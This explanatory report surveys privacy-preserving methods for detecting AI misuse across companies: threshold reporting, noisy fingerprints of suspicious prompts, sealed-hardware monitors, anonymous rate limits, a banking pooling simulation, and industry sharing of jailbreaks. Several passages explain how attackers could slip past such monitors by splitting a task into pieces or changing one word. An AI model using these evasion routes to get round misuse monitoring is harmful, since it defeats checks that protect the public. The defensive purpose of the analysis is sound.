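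Threshold reporting keeps a value secret until enough participants have reported it. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes an inexpensive version for software developers who want to know how people use their programs. It uses secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them.

For a threshold of three, the key can be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis. Each participant reveals one point on the parabola. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two participants reveal nothing about the key. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key.

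STAR uses this idea as follows:

1. A participant sends a disguised form of its value to a "randomness server". The server applies a secret key and returns the result without learning the value.
2. The participant uses the result to derive an encryption key, a curve and a tag. Everyone with the same value gets the same three things.
3. The participant encrypts its value and sends it to a second server, along with the tag and one randomly chosen point on the curve.
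4. The second server groups the reports by tag. Once it has enough points in one group, it can work out the key and decrypt the value.

The first step stops the second server from guessing values. Without it, if there were only 1,000 possible values, the second server could work out the tag for each and look for matches. The guarantee therefore fails if the two servers cooperate. The second server can also see how many reports share a tag before it can read them, and it could add fake participants to reach the threshold for a value. Davidson and colleagues don't try to prevent this last attack. STAR does use very little computing time, with the second server needing about 20 seconds to process a million reports.

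STAR would add little within an ordinary AI service, because the provider has to read prompts to answer them. It could be more useful between organisations that don't want to share data with each other, such as business customers that keep their own conversations. Suppose a hacker uses keys stolen from five companies to send the same scripted prompt. If each company's monitor reports the prompt as suspicious and the threshold is three, the AI provider learns what the prompt was, but it learns nothing about a suspicious prompt that only one company received.

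Exact matching works badly if the hacker instead splits a task into five different pieces, because the five reports have different tags and no tag reaches the threshold. Changing one word in a repeated prompt also produces a new tag. A monitor could reduce this problem by reporting only the fixed part of a template, or the address of a server used in an attack.

To catch split tasks, each company could report a broader value, such as the name of the attack that a piece might belong to. Isak and Dressman's checklists of attack components could supply these names. All five pieces would then share the same value, and each company could attach the specific component as extra data, which STAR keeps hidden until the reports reach the threshold. But companies would report the same attack names for legitimate work by security teams and students, so a threshold of three would often reveal innocent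 activity. A higher threshold would protect these users better but miss more small campaigns.

### Matching requests that are similar

Even a single company may be unable to combine evidence from its own services. For example, privacy rules can prevent Microsoft's business assistant from sharing prompts with its consumer chatbot, so one service may detect an attack while another misses it for months. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) proposed in *BinaryShield* that services share fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead.

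BinaryShield removes names and other personal details from a prompt, turns the result into an embedding, and keeps only the sign of each number. It then flips some of the resulting bits at random to produce a fingerprint. Another service compares this fingerprint with those of its own prompts and looks for pairs that agree on unusually many bits.

BinaryShield keeps each bit of a prompt's fingerprint with probability *e*^α/(*e*^α + 1) and otherwise flips it, so a lower α gives more privacy. At α = 1, it keeps 73% of the bits. Two fingerprints of the same prompt then agree on about 61% of their bits, while those of unrelated prompts agree on about half. In a 1,000-bit fingerprint, the difference is about 107 bits, or nearly seven standard deviations, so the match is easy to find.

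Reliable matching requires many bits, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Each bit has an ε of 1, but the total for a 1,000-bit fingerprint can reach 1,000, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The protection for a whole prompt therefore depends on how hard it is to reconstruct text from the fingerprint in practice.

Gill and colleagues tested BinaryShield on attempts to override or bypass a model's instructions. It scored 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of matches that are correct, compared with 0.77 for an older kind of fingerprint. In a larger test meant to resemble a company's traffic, it matched related attacks correctly 79.2% of the time, which was 93% of the accuracy of a version without the privacy protections.

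BinaryShield can match reworded versions of one attack, which STAR can't do. But the pieces of a split task may have quite different meanings, so their fingerprints won't match. To link them, BinaryShield would need an embedding model that places requests with the same goal close together, such as the one in TwinGate. The fingerprints would then reveal something about users' goals, which may be as sensitive as their words.

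### Running the monitor in sealed hardware

Confidential computing lets a monitor read complete conversations while hiding them from the people who operate the machines. The monitor runs in encrypted memory on a special processor, which signs a statement identifying the exact program that is running. This is called remote attestation. The customer checks the statement against a version of the program that it or an auditor has inspected, and releases the key to its data only if they match.

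A sealed monitor could detect small campaigns because it wouldn't need to add noise or wait for a minimum number of similar requests. In the example of the five stolen keys, it could compare all five companies' conversations and recognise different pieces of one attack, without the companies seeing one another's data.

Users' privacy then depends on what the program is allowed to release. If it examined 200,000 groups of five accounts and wrongly reported one group in 10,000, it would expose 20 innocent groups, or 100 people, each time it ran. Releasing only the type and severity of each alert, as OpenAI does, would protect these people better but make the alerts harder to review.

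The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. Davidson and colleagues avoided this kind of hardware in STAR because they considered it expensive for small projects and potentially vulnerable to attack. Misuse monitors are particularly awkward to inspect because providers update them often, and each update requires a new inspection. Publishing the program would make inspection easier but also help attackers learn what it detects. Tetali lists updates, incident handling and deciding whom to trust among the remaining challenges.

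### Limiting use without knowing the user

Anonymous rate-limited credentials let a service limit each person's requests without knowing who sent them. A user signs up once, perhaps with an identity check, and receives a credential containing a secret number that the service never sees. For each request, the user's software combines the secret with the date and a counter to make a one-time tag. The software also proves mathematically that the credential is genuine and the counter is within the daily limit. A user who has reached the limit has to reuse a counter value, which produces a tag the service has already seen and will reject.

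The service can't determine whether two requests came from the same person. This protects privacy but makes split tasks harder to detect, because seven pieces from one user look like requests from seven different users. The provider would have to link them by their text alone, as TwinGate does.

Limits are more useful against misuse that needs a large volume of requests, such as Alibaba's distillation. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of about 3,500. An ordinary limit on named accounts would work just as well, but the credentials give honest users more privacy. They work only if the service issues no more than one to each person.

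### Which methods are in use?

Some of these methods are well established for other purposes, but few are used against AI misuse. For instance, Google has used Urania to study ordinary use of its image tools, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). The table shows how far each method had developed by late 2026.

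| Method | Other uses | Use against AI misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries and clusters (Clio) | Research on how people use Claude | In use at Anthropic |
| Differentially private summaries (Urania) | Research on how people use Google's AI | Only an idea |
| Threshold reporting (STAR) | Large-scale collection of software usage data | Only an idea |
| Noisy fingerprints (BinaryShield) | None | Tested by researchers at Microsoft |
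| Confidential computing | Protecting data in the cloud | Proposed in Tetali's talk |
| Anonymous rate-limited credentials | Related tokens let web users skip CAPTCHAs | Only an idea |

### What banks gained from pooling in a simulation

Banks have the same problem with launderers who spread money over several institutions. If twelve people each deposit $8,000 and use six banks between them, each bank may see only two of the deposits. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested the benefits of combining such evidence.

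The researchers generated artificial payment data and planted money-laundering schemes in it. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts. The researchers then looked for the schemes in three ways, using the records of one institution, all the institutions in one country, or institutions across borders. They also compared ways of pooling the data:

- In a centralised system, institutions send encrypted or otherwise protected transactions to one place for analysis.
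- In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and passes on what the model has learned, but not the data.
- In a hybrid system, each country pools its own data centrally, and the countries use federated learning to train a model together.

According to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the project detected three times as much money laundering and reduced false positives by up to 80%. The best results came from a centralised system that analysed the network of payments between accounts across several countries.

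These gains probably overstate what banks would achieve in practice. The researchers designed the schemes themselves and included complex ones that crossed institutions and borders, the kind that pooling helps most to detect. The project also used machine learning, while many banks rely on fixed rules, so some of the improvement may have come from better models. Comparing one institution's view with the wider views still shows how much evidence a capable monitor can lose when it has data from only part of a network.

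The best-performing system would also be the hardest to set up legally. BIS notes that sending transactions across borders raises complex questions about data protection and laws that require data to stay in one country. Federated learning avoids some of these questions but may detect less. A bank that uses it can learn what a laundering network usually looks like, but can't see that two of its depositors belong to the same network as ten people at other banks. BIS has started a second phase of Aurora and a separate project, Hertha, on fighting financial crime while protecting privacy.

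### What AI developers share

AI developers share threat information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, its director told US lawmakers in June (Meserole, 2026). Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. *FMF Information Sharing*, on the Forum's website, lists three subjects: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous new capabilities.

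A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information on security flaws and shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for biological and cyber requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies next. It didn't report how many campaigns the members had stopped as a result, so the agreement's value is hard to judge.

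The blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting Chinese distillation. Distillation is a natural place to start because the companies face some of the same opponents and the campaigns are large and repetitive.

Companies already recognise most of this information as important. A jailbreak or a known attacker is a strong signal, and sharing it can work well, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in Kenya. Pooling weak signals would require companies to share evidence before they knew what it meant. If a campaign draws two flags at each of five companies, each company may have too little evidence to send a tip.

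Sharing such evidence is also harder to justify legally, because a list of accounts with two flags each would identify many innocent customers, while a list of jailbreaks need not identify anyone. Because the companies compete, the Forum also has to make sure that members comply with antitrust law and don't reveal one another's trade secrets. If several companies cut off the same customer because of a shared suspicion, the customer might have grounds to complain of collusion.

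Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act gives US banks some legal protection when they share suspicions about money laundering. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage AI developers to share information. Legal protection would make companies more willing to exchange suspicions, but it would not help innocent customers who are reported. Threshold reporting could help them, because a company would learn about another company's flagged request only if several others had reported it too.
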